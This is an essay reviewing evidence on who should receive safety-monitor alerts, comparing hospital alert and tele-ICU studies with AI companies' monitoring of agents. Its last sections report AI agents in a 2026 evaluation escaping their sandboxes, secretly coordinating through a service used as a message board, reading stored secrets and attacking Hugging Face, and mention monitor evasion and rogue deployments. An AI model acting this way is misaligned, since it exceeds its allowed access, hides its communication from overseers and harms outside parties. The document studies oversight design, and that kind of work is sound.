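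Newer trials mostly vary whether an alert is sent, rather than who receives it. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, a protocol from December 2025, describes a planned trial that would fit 200 patients in a London hospital with wearable sensors and randomise them to groups with or without alerts. The trial is far too small to show an effect on deaths.

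A Brazilian trial comes closer to testing how alerts are routed. Ribeiro, Sgorbissa and colleagues (2022), in *Automated documentation of vital parameters in wards using portable stations*, planned to compare automated with manual activation of a rapid response team. But their design randomises just two sets of three wards, one to each method, so it could not separate the effect of automation from any lasting difference between the sets, such as a more experienced head nurse. There still seems to be no published trial that randomises who receives the same alert.

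Some hospitals have escalation timers like those in the engineering standards, but a timer only helps if it sends the alert to someone with more authority. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, the system alerted the patient's nurse, reminded the nurse after 15 minutes and alerted the senior nurse in charge of the ward after 30. Only nurses received alerts in the study, so even after the last escalation, the person alerted could still need a doctor to order treatment.

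### Nurses who screen alerts

The most encouraging large study is *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which describes a program that identified high-risk patients from their electronic records. Nurses working remotely reviewed those patients' records and passed their findings to rapid response teams at the hospitals. The nurses could not treat anyone, but they decided which alerts needed a team's attention.

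Nineteen hospitals adopted the system at different times, so the researchers could compare patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals already using it with similar patients at hospitals not yet using it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, those at hospitals with the system were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of reaching the threshold (relative risk 0.84, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.90).

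The hospitals adopted the predictive model, the remote nurses and the planned response together, without randomisation, so the study can't show how much the nurses contributed or whether alerts sent straight to the teams would have worked as well. It does show that an arrangement associated with fewer deaths can include people without authority to treat. The nurses had a task to perform with each alert and a team waiting for the result. First-tier analysts in a security operations centre have the same advantages.

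Madeleine Clare Elish, who described the moral crumple zone, later studied a system in which the team was less ready to listen. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), which she wrote with Elizabeth Anne Watkins, examines Sepsis Watch, a tool that Duke University Hospital introduced in its emergency department in 2018. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The tool estimated each patient's risk, and nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the results on a tablet. When the risk was high, the nurse telephoned the patient's emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat.

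The calls reversed the usual order, in which doctors tell nurses what needs doing. The nurse was also calling from elsewhere in the hospital about a patient she had not examined, and the doctor might have just left the bedside. Elish and Watkins found that nurses made the calls work by reading the patient's chart first so that they could answer questions, thinking about when to ring a busy doctor, and choosing words that would not sound like an accusation.

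Elish and Watkins call this *repair work*, the effort people put into fitting a new technology into a workplace it has disrupted. Their study rests on interviews and observation, so it cannot measure how many patients the calls helped. It does show that the chance of persuading a decider, a single number in the earlier formula, depends in practice on tact, timing and reputation.

The nurses at Duke had the same job title as the nurse in Kollef's trial, but in Kollef's trial the alert came with a team that could examine the patient. Authority to act on an alert depended on how each hospital had arranged the response.

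Staff without authority over treatment may still be able to act on an alert in other ways. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review of research related to nursing, describes a Canadian study of a system called CHARTwatch. Charge nurses and bedside nurses used its risk information to decide, without asking a doctor, whom to watch more closely and which nurse should look after which patient. The system also came with a set plan of care for high-risk patients, so the study cannot separate the effect of the nurses' decisions from the effect of the plan. A safety reviewer without authority to halt an AI agent could similarly use an alert to decide which logs to read next.

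### Authority in remote intensive care

Remote intensive care comes closer to a comparison of the same expert with and without authority. In a *tele-ICU*, specialists in one building monitor intensive care patients in other hospitals through cameras, records and live readings. Some programmes let these specialists order treatment, while others only let them advise the doctors and nurses at the bedside.

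*Decision-Making Authority During Tele-ICU Care Reduces Mortality and Length of Stay* (Kalvelage, Rademacher and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 studies, covering 477,637 patients, that compared standard care with and without a tele-ICU. Where the remote staff had decision-making authority, patients with a tele-ICU had a lower risk of dying in intensive care (risk ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.71 to 0.94). At that ratio, if ten in a hundred patients would have died without a tele-ICU, about eight would die with one. Where the remote staff only gave advice, the review found no advantage.

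The results for time spent in intensive care point the same way:

| Role of the remote staff | Change in intensive care stay against standard care | 95% interval | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making authority | 0.78 days shorter | 1.46 to 0.10 days shorter | 0.14 |
| Advice only | 0.31 days longer | 0.10 to 0.53 days longer | 0.005 |

Either the interval or the p-value in the first line, both taken from the abstract, must be wrong. A 95% interval that excludes zero should come with a p-value below 0.05, and this interval implies one of about 0.02. The p-value is more likely to be the misprint, because the other intervals and p-values for length of stay agree with each other.

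The estimated difference between the two groups of studies is about 1.1 days, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.8. If that interval is right, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but it is harder to tell whether authority caused it.

The results on deaths need more careful interpretation, because an effect that is statistically significant in one group of studies but not in another may be the same size in both if the second group is too small to show it. An older review, *The effect of telemedicine in critically ill patients* (Wilcox and Adhikari, 2012), separated tele-ICUs with continuous monitoring from those that offered only consultation. Continuous monitoring significantly reduced deaths (risk ratio 0.78). The estimated reduction for consultation was larger (0.64) but not significant; it came from only 2,142 patients, and its confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 2.07.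 A direct test found no sign that the two effects differed (p = 0.74).

That review grouped its studies by how closely the remote staff watched patients, not by how much they could decide. The two often go together, which is also a weakness of the later review by Kalvelage and colleagues. A hospital that lets a distant doctor order treatment probably trusts the programme more than one that only accepts advice. It may also pay for monitoring at night, have fewer specialists of its own, or have agreed its treatment rules with the remote team in advance. Any of these could reduce deaths, and the later review could not hold them constant because it compared groups of studies from different hospitals.

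### When the bedside doctor grants the authority

In *Managed Critical Care*, Essay, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at the University of Arizona studied authority using records from more than 200 American hospitals in the same large database. For each patient, the bedside doctor decided how much the remote team could do. The lowest category let the team act only in emergencies, the middle one also let it carry out agreed best practices, and the highest gave it full authority to intervene.

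Patients in the upper two categories had higher odds of dying than those in the lowest (adjusted odds ratio 1.25, 95% interval 1.17 to 1.33). At face value, this contradicts Kalvelage and colleagues, but Essay and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that bedside doctors granted more authority over the sickest patients.

That is plausible, but the data support it less firmly than one might expect. Severity scores at admission were similar in all three categories, and the analysis adjusted for them, so any extra illness must have been missed by the score or developed later. The study also excluded the 12,127 patients whose category changed during their stay, probably including many whose doctors handed over more authority as the patients got worse.

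Other choices in the analysis make the result hard to interpret in either direction. The analysis adjusted for length of stay and readmission to intensive care, which both come after the doctor sets the category and could result from it. It did not adjust for the type of hospital. Consulting doctors granted the higher categories more often than doctors who managed the patient themselves, perhaps because their patients were sicker or, as Essay and colleagues suggest, because they were less invested in the patient and wanted less liability.

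The figures from Essay and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that more remote authority does not harm patients. If hidden differences between patients are large enough to account for a 25% increase in the odds of death, they are also large enough to hide a real harm or benefit.

An AI company that studied its own records could make the same mistake. If managers let reviewers halt only the riskiest agents, incidents will be more common among those agents, even if the power to halt them prevents many incidents.

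### Expert advice without authority

It is easier to test whether advice alone helps, but the observational and randomised evidence disagree. The Hospitalist (2021) reported on a Cleveland Clinic study of 153,987 intensive care patients. Those with telemedicine were less likely to die within 30 days than those whose unit had no specialist on site around the clock (odds ratio 0.82). The study did not randomise patients, so units with and without telemedicine may have differed in other ways.

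The largest randomised trial, TELESCOPE (2024, summarised on the website Critical Care Reviews), found no such benefit. It randomised 30 intensive care units in Brazilian public hospitals and included 15,230 patients. In half of the units, a remote specialist led a video round with the local team every weekday and recommended treatment for each patient, but the local doctors kept all the authority over treatment. The programme also offered these units treatment protocols and monthly feedback on their performance.

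The units with remote rounds did not discharge patients sooner. Stays averaged 8.1 days in those units and 7.1 days in the others, but after adjustment, chance could explain the difference. Hospital mortality was 41.6% with the rounds and 40.2% without them (adjusted odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.78 to 1.12).

The local teams accepted 74% of the 151,723 recommendations, so authority to treat could at most have forced through the remaining quarter. The refused recommendations might have included the most important advice, since doctors tend to resist recommendations that would change their plans, but they might equally have included advice that was wrong for the patient and that the bedside doctors were right to refuse.

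TELESCOPE's result may be due more to its setting than to the specialists' lack of authority. Almost three-quarters of the patients arrived after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun, and both groups received COVID-19 protocols and training. The remote rounds took place on only 68% of planned days. Even with good advice, a patient cannot leave intensive care if no other ward has a free bed. The specialists also gave scheduled advice about every patient, whereas an alert is unscheduled and concerns one patient who may be in danger. The trial is therefore better evidence about daily or weekly reviews of an AI system than about live alerts.

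The most recent systematic review, *Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious than earlier ones. It covers 26 studies with about 2.2 million patients but does not combine them into one estimate, because the programmes and methods differed too much. Only three were randomised. Two of these, including TELESCOPE, found no evidence of a difference in intensive care deaths, and the third favoured standard care, though the reviewers had very little confidence in this evidence. Carina Benstoem and Sandra Dohmen worked on both this review and the 2021 review that credited authority to treat with saving lives.

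All 26 studies compared a tele-ICU with standard care rather than with another kind of tele-ICU, so none directly tested authority to order treatment against authority only to advise. A direct test would keep the same remote doctors, screens and hospitals, and randomly assign whether the doctors could order treatment for each patient or had to ask. This should be feasible, since the hospitals in the Arizona study already set the remote team's authority for each patient individually.

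## Studies of recipients: attention, distress and blame

The hospital trials measured deaths and days in hospital but mostly did not measure how the alerts affected the nurses who received them. Needless alarms may dull a nurse's attention. Learning of a danger she can't remove may distress her, and if the patient dies, others may blame her because she knew. Researchers have studied each of these effects, but in different groups of people and with different methods, and they have rarely varied how much authority the recipient had.

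### Response times after needless alarms

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues looked for alarm fatigue by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They used up to six cameras in each room and recorded 40 patients for 210 hours, half in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. Reviewers watched the recordings and classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, staff to treat the patient or consult a colleague at the bedside. By that test, 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward were not actionable.

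The researchers also timed how long a nurse took to reach the room, or look in through a door or window, when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was there. They grouped 647 of these alarms by how many needless alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes until half were answered | Intensive care: minutes until 90% were answered | Ward: minutes until half were answered | Ward: minutes until 90% were answered |
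|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

As needless alarms increased, the typical response in intensive care became ten times slower. On the ward, the typical response barely changed and was slightly quicker after the most needless alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower. Only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward followed 80 or more needless ones.

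Alarm fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could other things. A patient whose sensor keeps slipping produces many needless alarms, and a nurse who knows about the sensor has good reason not to hurry. A nurse may also be slow because she is busy with a sicker patient. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness.

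Bonafide's group then ran a larger study in one medical unit of the same hospital, with 100 patients, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video, which let them account for several influences at once. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. This time, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on how quickly nurses responded.

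Response times varied with workload, the type of alarm and the patient's earlier alarms. Nurses took 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 when they had more than two. They answered alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 for other alarms. They also responded faster if an earlier alarm from the same patient had needed treatment, taking 5.5 minutes rather than 10.7. The CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the hospital's own summary, adds that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. This looks more like skill at guessing which alarms matter than dulled attention. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit* describes another study in which nine nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because the situation was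 reassuring, such as when a medical team was already in the room.

The larger study considerably weakens the case that needless alarms by themselves slow people down. It is less reassuring about AI monitors, because a nurse has often just seen the patient and may know the family, while someone reading alerts about an AI agent may have only the alert and the log.

Alerts on a doctor's computer are a closer match to monitor alerts, since they arrive as text among other work. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed nearly 1.6 million alerts to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the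 same patient.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. Receiving many reminders together, or the same ones repeatedly, therefore seems to matter more than gradual fatigue. However, the study compared different clinicians, and the reminders may have been less suitable for the patients of those who received more of them.

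Experiments with drivers also conflict. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers heeded a warning system less when it gave more false alarms, and others in which the false alarm rate made little difference. In one study, unreliability even helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

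### Whether a view-only alert works like a false one

People learn how to treat an alarm partly from what happens after they answer it. When a safety reviewer opens an alert about an AI agent she can't halt, there is nothing for her to do, even if the alert is true, just as there is nothing for a nurse to do when she answers a false alarm. After a few hundred such alerts, the reviewer might open them as slowly as if they had all been false.

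The alarm studies do not test this inference. The needless alarms in those studies required no action from anyone, whereas a true view-only alert requires action from somebody else. Bonafide and colleagues counted an alarm as actionable even when it only led to a consultation at the bedside. At the hospital in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, physicians carry out, order or help to decide every intervention that follows an alarm, so the paper's "actionable" alarms also include many that a nurse could not resolve on her own authority. By these definitions, an alert would be actionable if the reviewer is allowed to escalate it and somebody must answer it.

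The closest evidence on authority comes from interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, found that some clicked through alerts automatically when they had little say in the decision, such as when a senior colleague had told them to prescribe the drug. They also gave low priority to alerts that went to a whole team. One explained, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". But a doctor who was personally responsible for patients' discharge medicines was "always very grateful" for alerts about them.

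These accounts fit the idea that people stop reading alerts they can do little about, and the worry that wide distribution makes each reader less careful. But the doctors were describing their own habits, and Newton and colleagues did not check those descriptions against records of what the doctors clicked. A junior doctor also has more power than a view-only reader, because she can ring her senior or refuse to write the prescription.

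In the New York records, however, nurse practitioners, who usually have less standing than physicians, were about four times as likely to accept drug alerts, though both groups accepted fewer than 1% of them. This is weak evidence against the idea that lower standing makes clinicians more dismissive of alerts. But the nurse practitioners could prescribe, so the comparison has little bearing on people with no authority at all.

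The Philadelphia nurses responded more quickly after an alarm that had needed treatment, which suggests that attention may depend on whether earlier alarms turned out to be true rather than on whether the recipient could act on them. If so, a company could keep a view-only reader attentive by telling her how each case ended.

Researchers could test this by giving three groups of reviewers the same alerts. One group could pause the agent, another could only read, and the third could only read but would learn the outcome of every case. If the researchers mixed in alerts they already knew to be true or false, they could compare how quickly and accurately each group judged them. The results could change the catch-rate calculation, which assumed that the reader notices half of the alerts the decider misses. If boredom halved that share, the gain from giving the reader an escalation right would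 fall from three percentage points to one and a half.

### Moral distress and control at work

An overseer who keeps paying attention to alerts they cannot act on may become distressed. In 1984 the philosopher Andrew Jameton coined the term *moral distress* for a problem he saw among nurses. *The level of moral sensitivity among nurses* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the term's original meaning as knowing or believing in the right action but feeling unable to take it because of organisational or other outside constraints. For instance, a nurse may be sure that a treatment only prolongs a patient's pain but have to keep giving it.

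The safety reviewer's situation looks similar only when she is confident that the agent should stop. In the earlier illustration, fewer than 2% of the alerts were true, so on most days she would feel doubt or irritation rather than moral distress. The risk of moral distress is greatest in the rare clear case, especially if she has objected and then watched the research team carry on.

*Moral injury* is a related and more severe condition. *Moral injury and mental health among health-care workers during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a meta-analysis, describes it as distress that may follow from "perpetrating or witnessing" acts that violate one's moral code. A view-only reader can only witness such acts. The meta-analysis found moderate associations between moral injury and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety, depression and burnout. Most alerts about an AI agent will show nothing as grave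 as what health-care workers saw in the pandemic, though an alert about a user who plans to kill someone might.

The *demand-control model*, which the American sociologist Robert Karasek published in 1979, explains stress at work without reference to ethics. According to the model, a job is most stressful when it demands a lot and gives the worker little control over how to meet those demands. Control includes the authority to make decisions and the chance to use one's skills. Demanding work with plenty of control can help people learn. Karasek also worried that people in undemanding jobs with little control may lose skills and initiative.

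By this account, a reviewer who must read 51 long logs a day and has no say in what follows has the most stressful kind of job. Sending her only one alert a week would remove most of the demand but leave her with a passive job, which could weaken the judgement the company wants from her. Under this model, it is therefore better to give her some control, such as an escalation right, than just to send her less.

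The difference between the theories matters because a company could fix one problem without fixing the other. Sending an overseer fewer alerts would reduce her workload, but a single alert about a danger that nobody stops could still cause her moral distress.

### Evidence from surveys of hospital staff

The best recent estimates come from hospitals. *Moral Distress and Emotional Exhaustion in Healthcare Professionals* (Orgambídez, Borrego and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 studies covering 2,425 people in total and found a correlation of 0.33 between moral distress and emotional exhaustion (95% interval 0.27 to 0.39). The paper calls this correlation strong, but differences in moral distress account for only about 11% of the variation in exhaustion (0.33² ≈ 0.11).

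*Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports a higher correlation, 0.55, between alarm fatigue and burnout, based on a limited number of studies. The two figures come from different groups of staff and different measures, so the gap between them may not mean that the nuisance of alarms is more closely linked to burnout than moral conflict is. Questionnaires about alarm fatigue also ask nurses how tired and irritated they are by alarms, which overlaps with burnout.

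People with more moral distress also think more often about quitting. In *Measuring moral distress in Swedish maternal and neonatal healthcare*, 32% of staff with high moral distress often or always intended to leave, compared with 14% of other staff. The highly distressed staff were also more likely to have severe burnout complaints (21% compared with 7%).

None of these figures shows that lacking authority causes the harm. Short staffing can both burn nurses out and keep them from doing what they think is right. Burnout may also come first, since exhausted people may see more of their work as morally wrong. Maunder, Heeney and colleagues suspected that burnout and moral distress make each other worse. For *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job* (2023), they surveyed 213 hospital workers six times over 15 months to find out which came first.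 Repeated surveys can establish the order of events, but they can't rule out a common cause such as a bad manager.

The part of moral distress that comes from the institution is also hard to isolate. *Empathy as a Conditional Resource*, a 2026 survey, measured distress about the wider system separately from distress about the care of individual patients. System distress correlated slightly more closely with burnout than patient distress did (0.37 against 0.30), as would be expected if institutional constraints do particular damage. But the two kinds of distress correlated so strongly with each other (0.82) that the survey's results are hard to attribute to one or the other.

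Unlike the safety reviewer, nurses touch the patients and often carry out the treatment they object to, which probably makes their distress worse. Content moderators and security analysts would be better comparisons because, like the reviewer, they spend their days reading flagged material on a screen. But no published study of either group seems to separate the effect of lacking authority from that of workload or, for moderators, of seeing disturbing images.

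A company with several dozen reviewers could learn more by giving a randomly chosen half of them the right to escalate alerts for three months, sending both halves the same alerts, and measuring strain before and after. If the two groups fared alike, any strain they shared would more likely come from the alerts or the workload than from a lack of authority.

### Mock jurors and the radiologist

Other people assign blame, so researchers study it by describing an accident and asking who was at fault. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, people acted as jurors in an invented malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an "AI penalty": a radiologist may look more culpable if an AI system detected the abnormality he missed. Michael Bernstein, who worked on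 the study, said the size of the effect surprised the team.

When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient. That share fell to a third when the researchers told them the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong.

In hindsight, a correct alert looks like a warning that any sensible person would have heeded. Jurors see the one true alert but not the fifty or so false ones the reader had to go through that day. If a company printed the monitor's track record on each alert, such as "about one in fifty of these is true", investigators would have a fairer picture of what the reader knew.

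A follow-up study in *Nature Health* tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected the verdict. According to Penn State, 282 people read one of two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. In both versions, he missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% of the jurors thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice.

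Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist who read once, but the increase calculated from the percentages is a little over 40%. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference of 22 percentage points is roughly 11 to 33, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

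In both versions, the radiologist had the same alert and the same authority, and made the same mistake. The jurors blamed him less when he had also formed his own judgement before seeing the alert. A reader of monitor alerts might likewise be blamed less if she writes down her own assessment before seeing the decider's. AJMC (2026) cautions that the study can't predict real verdicts, and that nobody yet knows whether a second reading helps when the AI itself misses the problem.

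An experiment with 2,000 American adults looked at physicians who accept or reject an AI system's treatment advice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors who follow such advice, even when it departs from standard care, probably face less legal risk than many of them fear. Together with the AI penalty, this suggests that people judge a professional more harshly for going against an AI system whose output proves correct than for going along with one, but someone with a view-only alert can do neither.

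### The experiment that is missing

Everyone the jurors judged had the authority to act. The radiologist could have reported a bleed, and the physicians in the other study could have chosen a different treatment. The experiments therefore can't show whether jurors would excuse someone who knew about a danger but had no power to stop it.

No published experiment seems to vary an overseer's authority while holding her knowledge constant, and then ask other people whether they blame her. The drone study by Faas and colleagues comes closest, but even its most restricted participants could still take one action. They also rated their own responsibility, and people may judge themselves quite differently from how strangers would.

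Either result is plausible. Jurors might reason, as Sterz and colleagues do, that a person without causal power is not responsible. Or they might focus on the record of when the overseer opened the alert and ask why she didn't phone somebody, a risk suggested by Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone.

The experiment would be cheap to run. Four groups would each read a version of a story in which an agent leaks private data 40 minutes after an alert. The versions would vary whether the reviewer opened the alert or never received it, and whether she could halt the agent. With about 170 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 65% in the share of mock jurors who blame her. They could add a version in which she objected in writing and the research team ignored her, to test how much a written objection protects her from blame. The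 results would still come from people reading a story, not from a real court or employer.

### Being kept uninformed

Withholding an alert can also hurt the person it was meant to spare. Suppose the reviewer learns from the news that an agent leaked her colleagues' records, and that a monitor had flagged it while she was on shift. She may feel guilty for not noticing, or angry that the company did not trust her with the alert. She could also feel betrayed. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who developed the idea of moral injury from his work with American Vietnam War veterans, considered betrayal by people in authority central to it.

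Direct evidence for this is scarce. Some doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues found it tiring to lack a relevant alert because they had to hunt for the information themselves. One complained of needing six clicks to get one answer, and would have welcomed a single alert that all of a patient's blood results were back. This complaint was about wasted effort in the doctor's own cases, not about secrecy. The air traffic controllers who didn't want to give up their collision display valued information they had no authority to act on, but they were already used to having it.

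The two kinds of harm would also come at different times. Someone who receives every alert may feel some strain every day, whereas someone kept uninformed is distressed only if harm occurs and she finds out. Annual staff surveys would pick up the daily strain but probably miss the rarer shock, so a company that relied on them could underestimate the harm done by withholding alerts.

Secrecy may do more damage than the lack of live alerts. If a company told its reviewers in advance which alerts go only to the research team, and let them read the record a week later, the reviewers would have less reason to feel deceived after an incident. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would feel less deceived.

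## Company reports: how AI developers route monitor alerts

AI companies have begun to describe what happens to their monitor alerts. After a serious failure in July 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account of who had noticed what and when. The companies wrote most of this material about themselves and chose what to include, so it is better evidence of their rules than of how well those rules work.

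### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the AI agents its own staff use to write code. According to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a forum post by a staff member who worked on it, the monitor covered 99.9% of these agents' traffic. The rest came mostly from custom or local setups. The monitor was an AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that read everything the agent saw and did, including its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

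The technology news site SecurityBrief reports that the monitor checked tens of millions of trajectories, or records of an agent's work on a task, in the first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model deliberately works towards hidden aims. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's own testers, who were provoking bad behaviour on purpose. The Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed the moderate alerts.

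A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, compared with 51 a day in the earlier invented example. At five minutes per log, one person could read a day's alerts in about 35 minutes. The volume of alerts at this level of severity is therefore a weak reason for OpenAI to keep them from a second reader.

However, a monitor may also produce few alerts because it misses most bad behaviour. OpenAI's main evidence that its monitor does not is that it flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. A commenter on the forum post called employee reports "a pretty low bar" and asked how the monitor performed against attacks designed to evade it. The post's author replied that the models' reasoning currently seemed likely to reveal plans for such attacks, and that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was a high priority. Outside testers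 later found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. They included staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their safeguards, which had earlier found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

Another commenter doubted that a model would report misbehaviour by a copy of itself. The author shared the concern and said that several monitors, including older models, checked each trajectory. This helps only if the older models do not share the newer one's blind spots.

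The author explains where serious cases go and how quickly, but not whether reviewers may halt the agent. The monitor checked actions after the agent took them, so the agent may already have finished its task by the time a reviewer opens a case. Reviewers of a finished task need authority to change the system rather than to stop it. According to SecurityBrief, a faster version of the monitor could eventually check actions before agents take them.

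### Anthropic, Google and Meta

At Anthropic, as described earlier, the real-time classifier ends the task itself and leaves people to decide what happens next.

In early 2026 METR also examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's permission, but that they lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust. The finding gives all four companies a reason to want working alerts, but it does not establish who at Google DeepMind or Meta receives an alert or who may halt a run.

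OpenAI's procedures are easier to examine partly because the company had to explain why they failed. A company that has explained less about its procedures may have better or worse ones.

### Who knew what before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. They escaped their sandboxes by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them software packages. They had also used that service as a message board, although OpenAI meant each agent to work alone.

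OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations, so the coding-agent monitor was no help. But other tools and some people noticed parts of what was happening. The following timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people learned | Who learned it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team | The report does not specify |
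| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | Responders, who traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | The package service had failed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Responders, whose leaders were unaware of the message board | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
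| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | Asked whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of the package service's credentials | Responders | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. By 11 July, 46 days had passed since agents first used the package service to reach the internet, and two weeks since the on-call staff gave their advice.

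Responders found the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know it existed. Communication had failed within the response organisation, as well as between it and the team that noticed the agents in May. OpenAI doesn't explain how this happened. Perhaps the June case ended once staff decided not to stop the run, and nobody connected it with the failure in July.

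The leaders' ignorance mattered because OpenAI was about to restart the tests. Rebuilding the package service wiped the message board, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service and set up a new board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

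The next alert in OpenAI's timeline came on 19 July and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI rather than at Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI did not connect the activity to Hugging Face's announcement until 20 July.

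Stopping all the models took even longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but they then found another copy running and shut it down on 29 July. By then nobody doubted that the models should be stopped, so the delay arose because staff lacked the means to stop them, not the permission.

### What the late-May team could have done

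In its account, OpenAI does not identify the internal team that noticed the agents in late May, explain what the team did with the information, or say whether it could have stopped anything. Although the team resembles a safety reviewer who sees an alert but has no authority over the run, the remedy would depend on those missing details.

If the team could have stopped the agents and chose not to, it needed a clearer rule about when to stop them, and more authority would not have helped. If it reported the problem and nobody answered, it needed the right to escalate. If it told nobody because the behaviour seemed no more than a curiosity, it needed to know which behaviour to report and to whom.

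In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that there were weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs of misalignment" and that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report published the same day uses the milder "could have".

METR and Redwood's investigation cannot settle the question either. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven agreed questions about the models, their instructions and behaviour, and the test they were taking. The scope excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned its remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives a starting date of 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts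 it read were from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude late May. The alert of 27 June fell within METR's dates, but none of the seven questions covered how staff had handled it.

### The advice not to stop

It is also unclear how much authority the on-call staff had on 27 June. OpenAI writes that they "advised" that stopping was not required, but does not say whom they advised. They may have made the decision themselves, or someone with the power to stop the run may have relied on their opinion.

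In either case, the monitor had worked, and people had read the alert and correctly traced it to its source, but they misjudged how much it mattered. A second reader might catch this kind of mistake, especially one who knew something the first did not. Someone from the late-May team could have told the on-call staff that for a month agents had been leaving one another messages and getting onto the internet. The case therefore gives some support to showing alerts to people without authority to act on them, provided somebody has to listen to those people.

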